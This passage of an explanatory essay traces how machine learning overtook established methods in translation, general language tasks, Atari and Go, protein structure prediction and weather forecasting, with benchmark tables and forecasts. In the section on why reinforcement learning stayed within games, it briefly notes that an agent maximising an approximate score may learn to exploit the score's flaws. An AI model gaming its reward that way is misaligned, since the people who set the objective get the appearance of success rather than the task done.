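The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of each key. In the original design d_k is 64, so the network divides the scores by its square root, 8. Without this step, large scores would push nearly all the weight onto one word, and training would slow down. Each layer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side so that they can pick up different relationships between words. Since the formula ignores word order, the network adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position.

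The computer can update all three words at the same time, and any two words in a sentence are one step apart. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sentence's length.

The table gives BLEU scores on the two standard tests, with estimates by Vaswani and colleagues of the arithmetic operations used in training.

| System | English to French | Operations | English to German | Operations |
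|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | – | 20.7 | – |
| Google's recurrent network, 2016 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Eight of Google's networks together | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Small transformer, 2017 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer, 2017 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

English to German is the cleanest comparison because the large transformer and Google's single network used the same amount of computing. The transformer scored 3.8 points higher. On English to French, it led Google's eight networks by about half a point, and even that lead is uncertain because the paper gives the transformer's score as 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the discussion of results. But the eight networks used nearly fifty times as much computing as the transformer, and Google's single network used six times as much.

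The team also tried the transformer on parsing. Trained only on the standard set of 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network and 91.7 for the best comparable parser. The team had barely adjusted the design for parsing, so the result was an early sign that it would be useful beyond translation.

### Pretraining and general language tasks

Most language tasks had few labelled examples, and pretraining on ordinary text reduced the need for them. Two transformers from 2018, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, learned this way. GPT predicted the next word, and BERT filled in hidden words using the text on both sides. Researchers then trained each network a little further on labelled examples of a particular task. The two models beat specialised systems on most of the tasks their makers tried.

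Before this, different language tasks needed different kinds of programs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing*, sort these into seven formats, such as choosing a label for a text or picking an answer out of a passage. Finding names of people and places alone used three formats, depending on whether one name could appear inside another or be split into pieces.

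Pretrained models let researchers restate one task as another. For example, to test whether one sentence follows from another, they could join the two with a gap and see whether the model filled it with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Sun and colleagues examine seven groups of tasks, including sorting, summarising and parsing texts, and for each group cite work that recasts the task as predicting missing words or the words that come next.

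GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could attempt a new task from a written instruction and a few examples, with no change to its weights. It was often less accurate than a model trained for the task, but the same network could be used for a very wide range of language problems.

General language tasks were a second opening, separate from translation. Its boundaries are less definite because these tasks had dozens of established methods and main tests, while translation had one of each. Pretraining also changed the classes of tasks, since tasks that had needed different output formats could now share one.

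### An efficiency gap that grows with scale

The 2017 scores do not show how much of the later progress came from the transformer and how much from the larger budgets that followed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. They compared how much computing each design needed to reach the same loss in predicting the next word.

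The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. One version used current techniques, and a "retro" version lacked four improvements made since 2017. The LSTM followed a strong recipe from just before the transformer became dominant. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, separately for each design.

They then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computing C:

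loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The constant 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. In the paper's revised version, the exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means extra computing reduces the loss faster. Setting the transformer's loss equal to the LSTM's shows that the efficiency gap grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing nearly doubles the gap.

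In the revised paper, the gap is 7.9 times for the smallest models, 29 times for larger ones and about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. (The first version gave 6.3 times at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times at a loss of 4.4.) The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the change in slope came with the move away from LSTMs, and the four later improvements the team tested made little difference to the slope.

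Extending the curves to today's largest models makes these figures much less certain. The fits begin at 10¹⁶ operations, and leading models in 2025 used more than ten million times as many. The team's estimate of total efficiency gains up to 2023, most of which it attributes to the transformer, fell from 6,930 times in the first version to 3,360 times in the revision. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives anywhere from 485 to about 36,000 times, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations.

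The LSTM may also be able to perform better than it did in this test. Removing dropout alone lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Their LSTM had one layer, which worked better than two at these sizes. Google's translator had eight in each half, however, and depth may matter more in large models. Other features of the test favoured the LSTM. The passages were only 128 word pieces long, which gave the transformer little chance to benefit from linking distant words. Counting operations also leaves out the transformer's main practical advantage, which is that it keeps graphics processors busy. The figure of 77 is more reliable than those in the thousands because it needs a much shorter extrapolation.

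### One leap or many steps

People who expect the next breakthrough to be sudden and people who expect gradual progress both often cite the transformer. Its design came together in steps. Attention dated from 2014, and other researchers had already used self-attention for tasks such as reading comprehension. The transformer also borrowed shortcut connections between layers from image recognition. Within the team, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer contributed the scaling of the attention scores and the use of several heads. Using a single head lowered the translation score by 0.9 BLEU points, but a different way of marking positions made almost no difference.

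Scores on English to French also rose gradually, from 34.8 in 2014 to 41.2 in 2016 with recurrent networks, and the transformer added at most 0.6. Even after the transformer, other additions raised scores as much as a new design did. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports gains of 2.2 to 5 points over the group's own baselines from combining techniques, without a transformer.

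*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 230 models, estimates that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, or about 20% of the gains over nine years. This estimate uses a 7-fold efficiency gain, although Gundlach and colleagues cite a 60-fold gain from the same study. The study notes that its estimate may be too low if the transformer made it easier to use more computing power.

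The argument that the transformer was a leap depends on how quickly performance improves as training compute grows. If a new method only cuts the compute needed by a factor of seven, an older method can match it by using seven times as much, but no fixed multiple makes up for a faster rate of improvement. The experiments with small models support the claim that the transformer improves faster than the LSTM, and the English-to-German result shows that it had a clear advantage at equal compute as early as 2017. On this evidence, the transformer was a moderate improvement when it appeared and became a very large one as compute budgets grew. A forecaster who watched only for jumps in benchmark scores could have missed its importance.

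### The four dates

| | Translation | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Core method published | 2014 | 2017 |
| Data and computing power available | about 2013 | about 2017 |
| First beat the incumbent | 2015 | 2018 |
| Became the standard tool | 2017 | about 2020 |

The second row is an estimate. Translated text had been plentiful for years, and a well-funded laboratory could probably have afforded seven times AlexNet's processor time within about a year of AlexNet. For general language tasks, unlabelled text was also plentiful, and the transformer made much better use of the available chips. In translation, the transformer became the leading design after the class of tasks had opened. The hardware tests in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) included only one recurrent network, Google's translator, along with a more accurate transformer.

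Both openings came about a year after publication, compared with more than twenty years for speech and images. Much of that difference depends on what counts as the core method. The LSTM dates from 1997, and other researchers tried to translate with a single neural network that same year. Counting from then, translation took 18 years. Neural language models date from about 2000, so general language tasks took about as long. The shorter lags apply when only the last missing piece is new and the data, chips and earlier ideas are already in place.

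## Go and video games, 2013 to 2019

The speech, image and language systems of the 2010s all learned from examples that included the right answer, such as a transcript, a label or the next word in a text. Games rarely come with such answers. A player may make hundreds of moves before learning who won, and even then nobody knows exactly which moves decided the result.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, usually called an agent, observes a state, such as the picture on a screen, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that may be zero most of the time. It tries to maximise the total reward from each point onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

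R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, delaying a point by 100 steps cuts its value to about 0.37.

Q-learning, a method from 1992, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. It uses an identity called the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = the average of [r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′)]

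Here s′ is the next state, and the agent looks for the best next action a′. The estimates begin as guesses. After each action, the agent moves its estimate on the left slightly towards the value on the right, which includes a reward it actually received. Over many games, credit for a reward spreads backwards to the moves that led to it.

Reinforcement learning had already had one famous success in the early 1990s, when TD-Gammon, a program that used a small neural network and played against itself, reached a superhuman level at backgammon. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) recount in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program into positions it would not otherwise try. Others showed that Q-learning could become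 unstable when combined with a neural network, and most of the field turned to simpler, linear methods.

### The Atari player

Mnih and his colleagues worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought. They combined Q-learning with a convolutional network, the same type as AlexNet, and trained it on games for the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s. The network received the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gave a value for each joystick action. The reward was the change in the game's score. The agent acted at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest value.

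Successive screens are almost identical, and the screens an agent sees change as its play improves, which both make training unstable. To address this, the team stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them, a method known as experience replay.

The table shows average scores on the seven games that the team tried.

| Game | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind's network | Expert human |
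|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The network beat the earlier learning methods on every game and the human on three. The human had practised each game for only about two hours, while the network trained on 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play. The network did worst on games that reward planning far ahead. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, worked on two of the hardest, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are so rare that random exploration seldom finds any. They made progress by starting the agent from points in the game that human players had reached.

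Outside researchers accepted the result quickly. Liang, Machado and colleagues called it dramatically better than earlier approaches, but found that simple linear methods also did well when given some of the network's built-in assumptions about images (*State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, 2015). The same design and training procedure worked across games, but a network trained on one game could not play another well (see the textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026).

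### Why Go resisted search

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. Chess has about 35 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 80 turns, which gives roughly 10¹²⁴ sequences of moves. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰. Go positions are also hard to score, because the stones are all alike and their value depends on the whole board.

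The incumbent method, Monte Carlo tree search, dates from 2006. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, largely random games from it to the end and counts how often each side wins, rather than scoring the position directly. It then spends more time on the moves that do well. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) reports that this method had brought programs to the level of a strong amateur by 2014. The best of them, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional who gave it four free stones at the start.

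### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used convolutional networks to process the 19-by-19 board as an image.

A policy network proposed moves. It learned from 30 million positions in human games and predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and soon won more than 80% of its games against the original.

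A value network evaluated positions by predicting who would win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

The search combined the two. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest sum of Q, the average result of that move so far, and a bonus:

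bonus ∝ P / (1 + N)

P is the probability that the policy network gave to the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose one move has a P of 0.4 and another has 0.1. After seven visits to the first move, its bonus has fallen from 0.4 to 0.05, so the search tries the other unless the first has had clearly better results. When the search reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end from there. After thousands of these passes, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most.

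The version that used both kinds of judgement won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one. The search also worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger, self-trained copy, presumably because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo still depended on human games and some hand-designed features of the board. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used neither. It also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and stopped playing quick simulated games to the end to evaluate positions.

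It began with random play. In each position, the search produced move probabilities π that were usually better than the network's own probabilities p. The network then adjusted its weights to imitate the search and to predict the winner, by reducing

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. (The full formula has a further term that keeps the weights small.) A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to imitate.

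*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, which isn't true in chess. AlphaZero didn't use this, and it learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with nearly identical settings, though with a separate network for each game.

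| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine, 2015 | Other Go programs | 494 wins in 495 games |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Top professionals, online | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days' training | The AlphaGo that beat Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days' training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
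| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days' training | 60–40 |

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the 100–0 result doesn't isolate the benefit of discarding human games. Using a newer design from image recognition added about 600 Elo points, as did merging the two networks. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. In a fairer test between two networks of the same design, the one that taught itself overtook the one trained on human moves within a day.

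### The forecasts

Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and introduced Monte Carlo tree search, estimated in Levinovitz's *The Mystery of Go* (Wired, 2014) when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap: "I think maybe ten years." He added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about a year and a half after the article appeared.

Others expected a longer wait. Levinovitz thought ten years might be too optimistic, and Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a 1997 New York Times article that suggested a hundred years or more. Even after the Fan Hui match, computer Go veterans Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland told Scientific American that they expected Lee Sedol to win.

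These forecasters knew the existing method well and extrapolated from its progress. Programs had improved quickly after 2005 and then slowed, so ten years was a reasonable estimate if programs kept using random playouts and added a little more Go knowledge, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommended. They saw no successful machine learning in programs meant to learn any game from its rules. DeepMind's Atari paper had been public for months by then, but it came from outside computer Go. When a physicist's blog reprinted part of the Wired article, one reader asked whether anyone had tried deep networks with reinforcement learning on Go, but predicted that the approach would fall short of the best programs.

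Forecasters also had little reason to expect such a large effort. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, including Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team, and the strongest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

One older forecast came close on the date. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, also predicted a wait of about ten years, until about 2017. But he expected chess-style search to succeed and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part. AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo methods, so his accuracy on the date was partly luck.

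### Why the method stayed within games

In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh says the result suggests that reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. That was true of Go, but Go has three properties that most everyday tasks lack.

The first requirement is a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves, and it ran 1,600 simulations before each move in training. Its network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A program tidying a kitchen or negotiating a contract can't calculate exactly what will follow from each action, so it would lose much of this advantage.

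The agent also needs an exact score, which the rules of Go provide by determining who won. There is no formula for whether a room is tidy enough or a letter is tactful, and an agent that maximises an approximate score may learn to exploit the score's flaws.

Finally, reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of trials. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At one minute per trial, a single physical robot would need more than nine years to complete that many, and it could break things along the way. This is one reason learned control of robots advanced much more slowly.

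DeepMind's researchers were fairly careful about these limits. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games with two opposed players and no hidden information. They also note that very similar algorithms had worked in robotics, industrial control and online recommendation. However, these include older, general reinforcement learning techniques, so this is weak evidence that AlphaGo's full method had spread. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems" such as protein folding, a much narrower ambition than doing everyday work.

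DeepMind and OpenAI tested the approach further on two video games. In StarCraft II, players command armies in real time and cannot see most of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human games, and in 2019 it reached the top league, above 99.8% of ranked players. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight each other. OpenAI's program, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), began with one-against-one games and progressed to full teams. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in a version limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

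Reinforcement learning could therefore succeed despite hidden information, long games and a huge choice of actions. But both games could be simulated, had a definite winner and allowed as many trials as the developers could pay for. Reinforcement learning became important to language models only in the 2020s, especially on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

Even a striking breakthrough can open only a narrow class of tasks and remain limited to it for years. The conditions AlphaGo needed were visible in 2016, and they were a better guide to how far it would spread than the difficulty of Go for people, which would have suggested that it would spread widely.

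### The four dates

| | Atari games | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Core method published | 1992 | 1992 to 2006 |
| Data and computing power available | about 2013 | about 2012 |
| First beat the incumbent | 2013 | 2015 |
| Became the standard tool | about 2015 | about 2018 |

For Atari, the core method is Q-learning, and the second date is when researchers published a common test environment for the games. For Go, the range starts with the rule AlphaGo used to improve its policy network and ends with Monte Carlo tree search. Records of human games were plentiful long before 2012, when AlexNet showed that graphics processors could train the necessary networks. The last row is a rough judgement, which for Go is based on the open-source programs, such as Leela Zero, that copied AlphaGo Zero's method.

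Video games opened to machine learning 21 years after 1992 and Go 23 years after, but both opened within about three years of the necessary data and computing power becoming available. Both also depended on the convolutional networks that had just succeeded at image recognition. Combining those networks with reinforcement learning was a change of method, so it can reasonably be counted as one further breakthrough, which opened two narrow classes of tasks.

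## Protein structure and weather, 2018 to 2025

DeepMind's researchers had hoped to tackle protein structure prediction after AlphaGo Zero, and it opened to machine learning within about three years. Weather forecasting followed soon after. In both fields, the winning systems learned from archives of past cases, as speech and image recognisers had, rather than through self-play, because no program can simulate a protein or the atmosphere exactly. Researchers in both fields had publicly compared rival methods for many years, so it is fairly easy to see when machine learning overtook the established ones.

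### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from a gene, but measuring the shape in a laboratory takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the structures of around 100,000 proteins were known, compared with billions of sequences. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to work out the shape from the sequence alone.

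Some researchers simulated the forces between atoms, but the calculations were too large even for proteins of moderate size. Others looked for clues in evolution. Related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein, and researchers line up these versions in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, one per row. If a laboratory has already measured the shape of a closely related protein, that shape can serve as a template.

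Even when there is no template, the alignment can suggest which parts of the chain are in contact, because amino acids that touch tend to change together. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch once the chain has folded. A mutation that makes one larger may leave too little room unless the other becomes smaller.

### CASP and its score

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, the organisers collect unreleased structures that laboratories have just solved or are about to solve. Entrants receive only the sequences and have three weeks to return their predictions. The hardest targets, called free modelling targets, have no detectable relative among known structures.

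The main score is GDT_TS, which the contest's assessors have used since 1998, according to *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016). It compares the predicted position of one carbon atom in each amino acid with the true position. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the score as the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. A prediction with 40% of these atoms within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å would score 70.

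### From AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2

*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that scores improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016 and that methods still failed on difficult proteins. The first large gains came from image recognition methods. Researchers treated a table of correlations between every pair of positions in the protein chain as an image, and trained convolutional networks to convert it into a second image, a table of the distances between those positions. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the share of the best entrant's most confident predictions of contacts between distant parts of the chain that were correct rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018, and that other groups improved as well.

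DeepMind's first entry, AlphaFold, came in 2018. It was a convolutional network 220 blocks deep, trained on roughly 29,000 proteins, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*. For each pair of positions in a protein, it assigned probabilities to many possible distances, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those probabilities.

CASP ranks its entrants by adding up z-scores, which measure how far each prediction stands above the average. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold's total on free-modelling targets was 52.8 and the next group's was 36.6. AlphaFold won clearly, but other groups were using similar methods. Its GDT scores on the hardest targets reached only about 60, and predictions at that level were still too coarse for most biological uses.

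The team then replaced the system completely. AlphaFold 2 entered the 2020 contest and won by a much larger margin.

| CASP, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Median GDT score, hardest targets | 87 | about 62 |
| Summed contest score | 244.0 | 92.1 |

The errors in the table come from Jumper and colleagues, and the summed scores come from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of smell and taste receptors. An error of 0.96 Å is less than the width of an atom, and AlphaFold 2's accuracy was competitive with that of laboratory measurements for most targets.

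The contest figures cover only 87 pieces of protein, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on structures that laboratories had published after its training data ended. On 3,144 chains without a close template, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. The two sets of proteins aren't directly comparable, but the larger test makes it unlikely that AlphaFold 2 did well only because of which proteins the contest included.

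### What language models contributed, and what biology did

AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure in four steps:

1. A search program finds relatives of the protein in sequence databases and lines them up. It also looks for templates.
2. The main network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of positions in the chain. In each of 48 blocks, the tables update each other, so a correlation in the sequences can change the estimate for a pair, and the estimate for a pair can change how the network reads the sequences.
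3. A further network treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece and repeatedly adjusts its position and rotation.
4. The system feeds its results back in as input and goes through the networks again, several times.

The second and third steps rely heavily on attention, which came from machine translation. The team also borrowed a training task from BERT, hiding some of the amino acids in the aligned sequences and training the network to fill them in. Learning which positions change together makes this task easier, so nobody had to program a formula for the correlations. AlphaFold 2 learned the task alongside its main one, rather than in a separate pretraining stage as BERT did.

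The team also borrowed an idea from image recognition. They ran a trained network on about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. This made up for some of the shortage of measured proteins.

The network's design draws on biology for the alignments and templates, and on geometry for a constraint on the table of pairs. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A cannot be more than 10 Å from C. The network therefore updates each pair using triangles of positions.

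These specialised parts mattered to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, which fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences. The team also removed components one at a time and found that many of them contributed. AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that attention was useful far from language, but it does little to show that a general design can move into a new science without specialists to adapt it. Computing power was a smaller obstacle, since training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's machine-learning chips.

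The method spread within two years. DeepMind published the code in July 2021. That same month, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to almost all human proteins. Structures from decades of laboratory work had covered 17% of the amino acids in those proteins. A year later DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly every catalogued protein.

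By the 2022 contest, researchers were using AlphaFold 2 to predict how several proteins fit together, although *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* notes that it remained difficult to predict how antibodies bind to their targets. AlphaFold 2 is also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other chains.

### How a conventional weather forecast works

Conventional weather forecasting, known as numerical weather prediction, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each. A computer uses the laws of physics to calculate the values a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Clouds and other features smaller than a box require approximate formulas, which introduce errors. A ten-day forecast can take hours on a supercomputer.

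The calculation also needs a starting point, which is an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere. Observations are patchy, so forecasters combine them with a recent short-range forecast in a step called data assimilation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses around 60 million observations for this. Small errors in the starting point grow quickly, so forecasting centres also run an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that begin from slightly different conditions.

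ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System, was widely regarded as the best in the world, so it was the model to beat. A standard test is to forecast the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level, because a map of this height shows the main flows of the atmosphere. Researchers score a forecast by its root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across all points. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes their shared archive of forecasts from the world's weather centres, which reached its 20th year in 2026.

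### The doubts of 2018

In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models based on machine learning* (2018), Dueben and Bauer of ECMWF asked whether a network trained on past weather could compete with models built on physics, a question they described as controversial. They kept their experiment deliberately small, reducing the globe to 60 by 31 points, nearly 700 km apart at the equator, and using little besides the 500-hectopascal height. They trained a network on 67,200 hourly maps to predict the change over the next hour, then ran it repeatedly to forecast further ahead.

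In some versions, chequerboard patterns developed near the poles and ruined the forecast. When Dueben and Bauer held the values there fixed, the forecasts stayed stable for up to about two weeks. They wrote that learned models had yet to match operational ones, and that a fair comparison would require training on the scale of a large supercomputing project. But they thought networks might eventually make physics-based models obsolete.

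Others had good reasons to doubt that machine learning could outperform conventional weather forecasting. *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, a set of lecture slides from 2020, points out that a conventional model tracks about a billion values and draws on decades of development. A later survey concluded that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before learned forecasts could do better.

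### Pangu-Weather and GraphCast

Learned forecasts beat conventional ones soon after that survey appeared. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) quotes the survey's verdict, then introduces Pangu-Weather, a transformer built at the Chinese company Huawei and adapted from a design for images. The team added height as a third dimension and let the network learn separate adjustments for different places on Earth, since weather behaves differently at the equator than at the poles.

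The team trained the network on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of past weather. They trained four versions, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Each step adds some error, so the program uses as few steps as possible. For a forecast 56 hours ahead, it runs the 24-hour version twice, the 6-hour version once and the 1-hour version twice, which makes 5 steps instead of 56. Each version took about 16 days to train on 192 graphics processors. Together they used roughly a thousand times AlexNet's processor time, on much faster chips.

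The table shows results for 2018, a year that the team had kept out of the training data.

| Test | Pangu-Weather | ECMWF's physics model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in 500-hectopascal height, 5 days ahead | 296.7 | 333.7 |
| Error in position of tropical cyclones, 3 days ahead | 120 km | 162 km |
| Error in position of tropical cyclones, 5 days ahead | 196 km | 272 km |

Dividing the first row by the strength of gravity gives height errors of about 30 metres for Pangu-Weather and 34 metres for the physics model. FourCastNet, the best earlier network, had an error of 462.5 in the same test, or about 47 metres. Across many variables, Pangu-Weather's errors were typically 10% lower than the physics model's, so it could forecast 10 to 15 hours further ahead with the same accuracy.

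*GraphCast* (2022) describes a different design, in which a network passes information between points on a mesh covering the globe. The network beat the most accurate operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 comparisons and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Because two groups reported similar wins with different designs, the result was unlikely to depend on one team's choices.

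Neither design was the kind of fundamental breakthrough that the surveyed forecasters had expected. They had underestimated how far existing methods could go with more data and computing power. *ArchesWeatherGen*, which presents a later learned weather forecasting system, explains that researchers typically start with a design from computer vision and add features suited to a round, layered atmosphere.

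### Were the comparisons fair?

Pangu-Weather had an advantage because it started from ERA5, the best available reconstruction of the weather, while the physics model started from the information available on the day. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that this made the cyclone test "somewhat unfair". Scoring forecasts against ERA5 also penalises a physics model whose small biases differ from ERA5's. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, which introduces a model combining physics with machine learning, avoids this penalty by scoring ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own operational record.

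Networks trained to reduce squared error also score better when their forecasts are smooth. Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to hit either of two towns and will leave the other calm. A forecast of strength 10 in one town and 0 in the other is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is off by 10 in both towns, so its squared errors add up to 200, and the average is 100. A forecast of strength 5 in both towns scores better because its squared errors always add up to 50, even though a storm of strength 5 never occurs.

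ECMWF's later results answer the objection about starting conditions. ECMWF runs its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), from the same starting conditions as the physics model, and reports gains of up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks (ECMWF, 2025). The objection about smoothing needed a different kind of test.

### Operational use and the position in 2026

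ECMWF put AIFS into regular operation on 25 February 2025, with support around the clock. An ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts, followed on 1 July. Both run alongside the physics model. AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy that the physics model needs to make a forecast, but it shows less local detail because its grid points are about 30 km apart rather than 9 km.

The US weather agency NOAA also runs learned models as a supplement. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that one of them needs only 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's main physics-based model for a 16-day forecast.

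Learned forecasts widened in scope in 2026. ECMWF added ocean waves to AIFS, and *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports wave-height errors about 10% lower than those of the Centre's conventional wave model. An experimental version now forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Snell (2026) says in *AIFS-SUBS* that it matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth.

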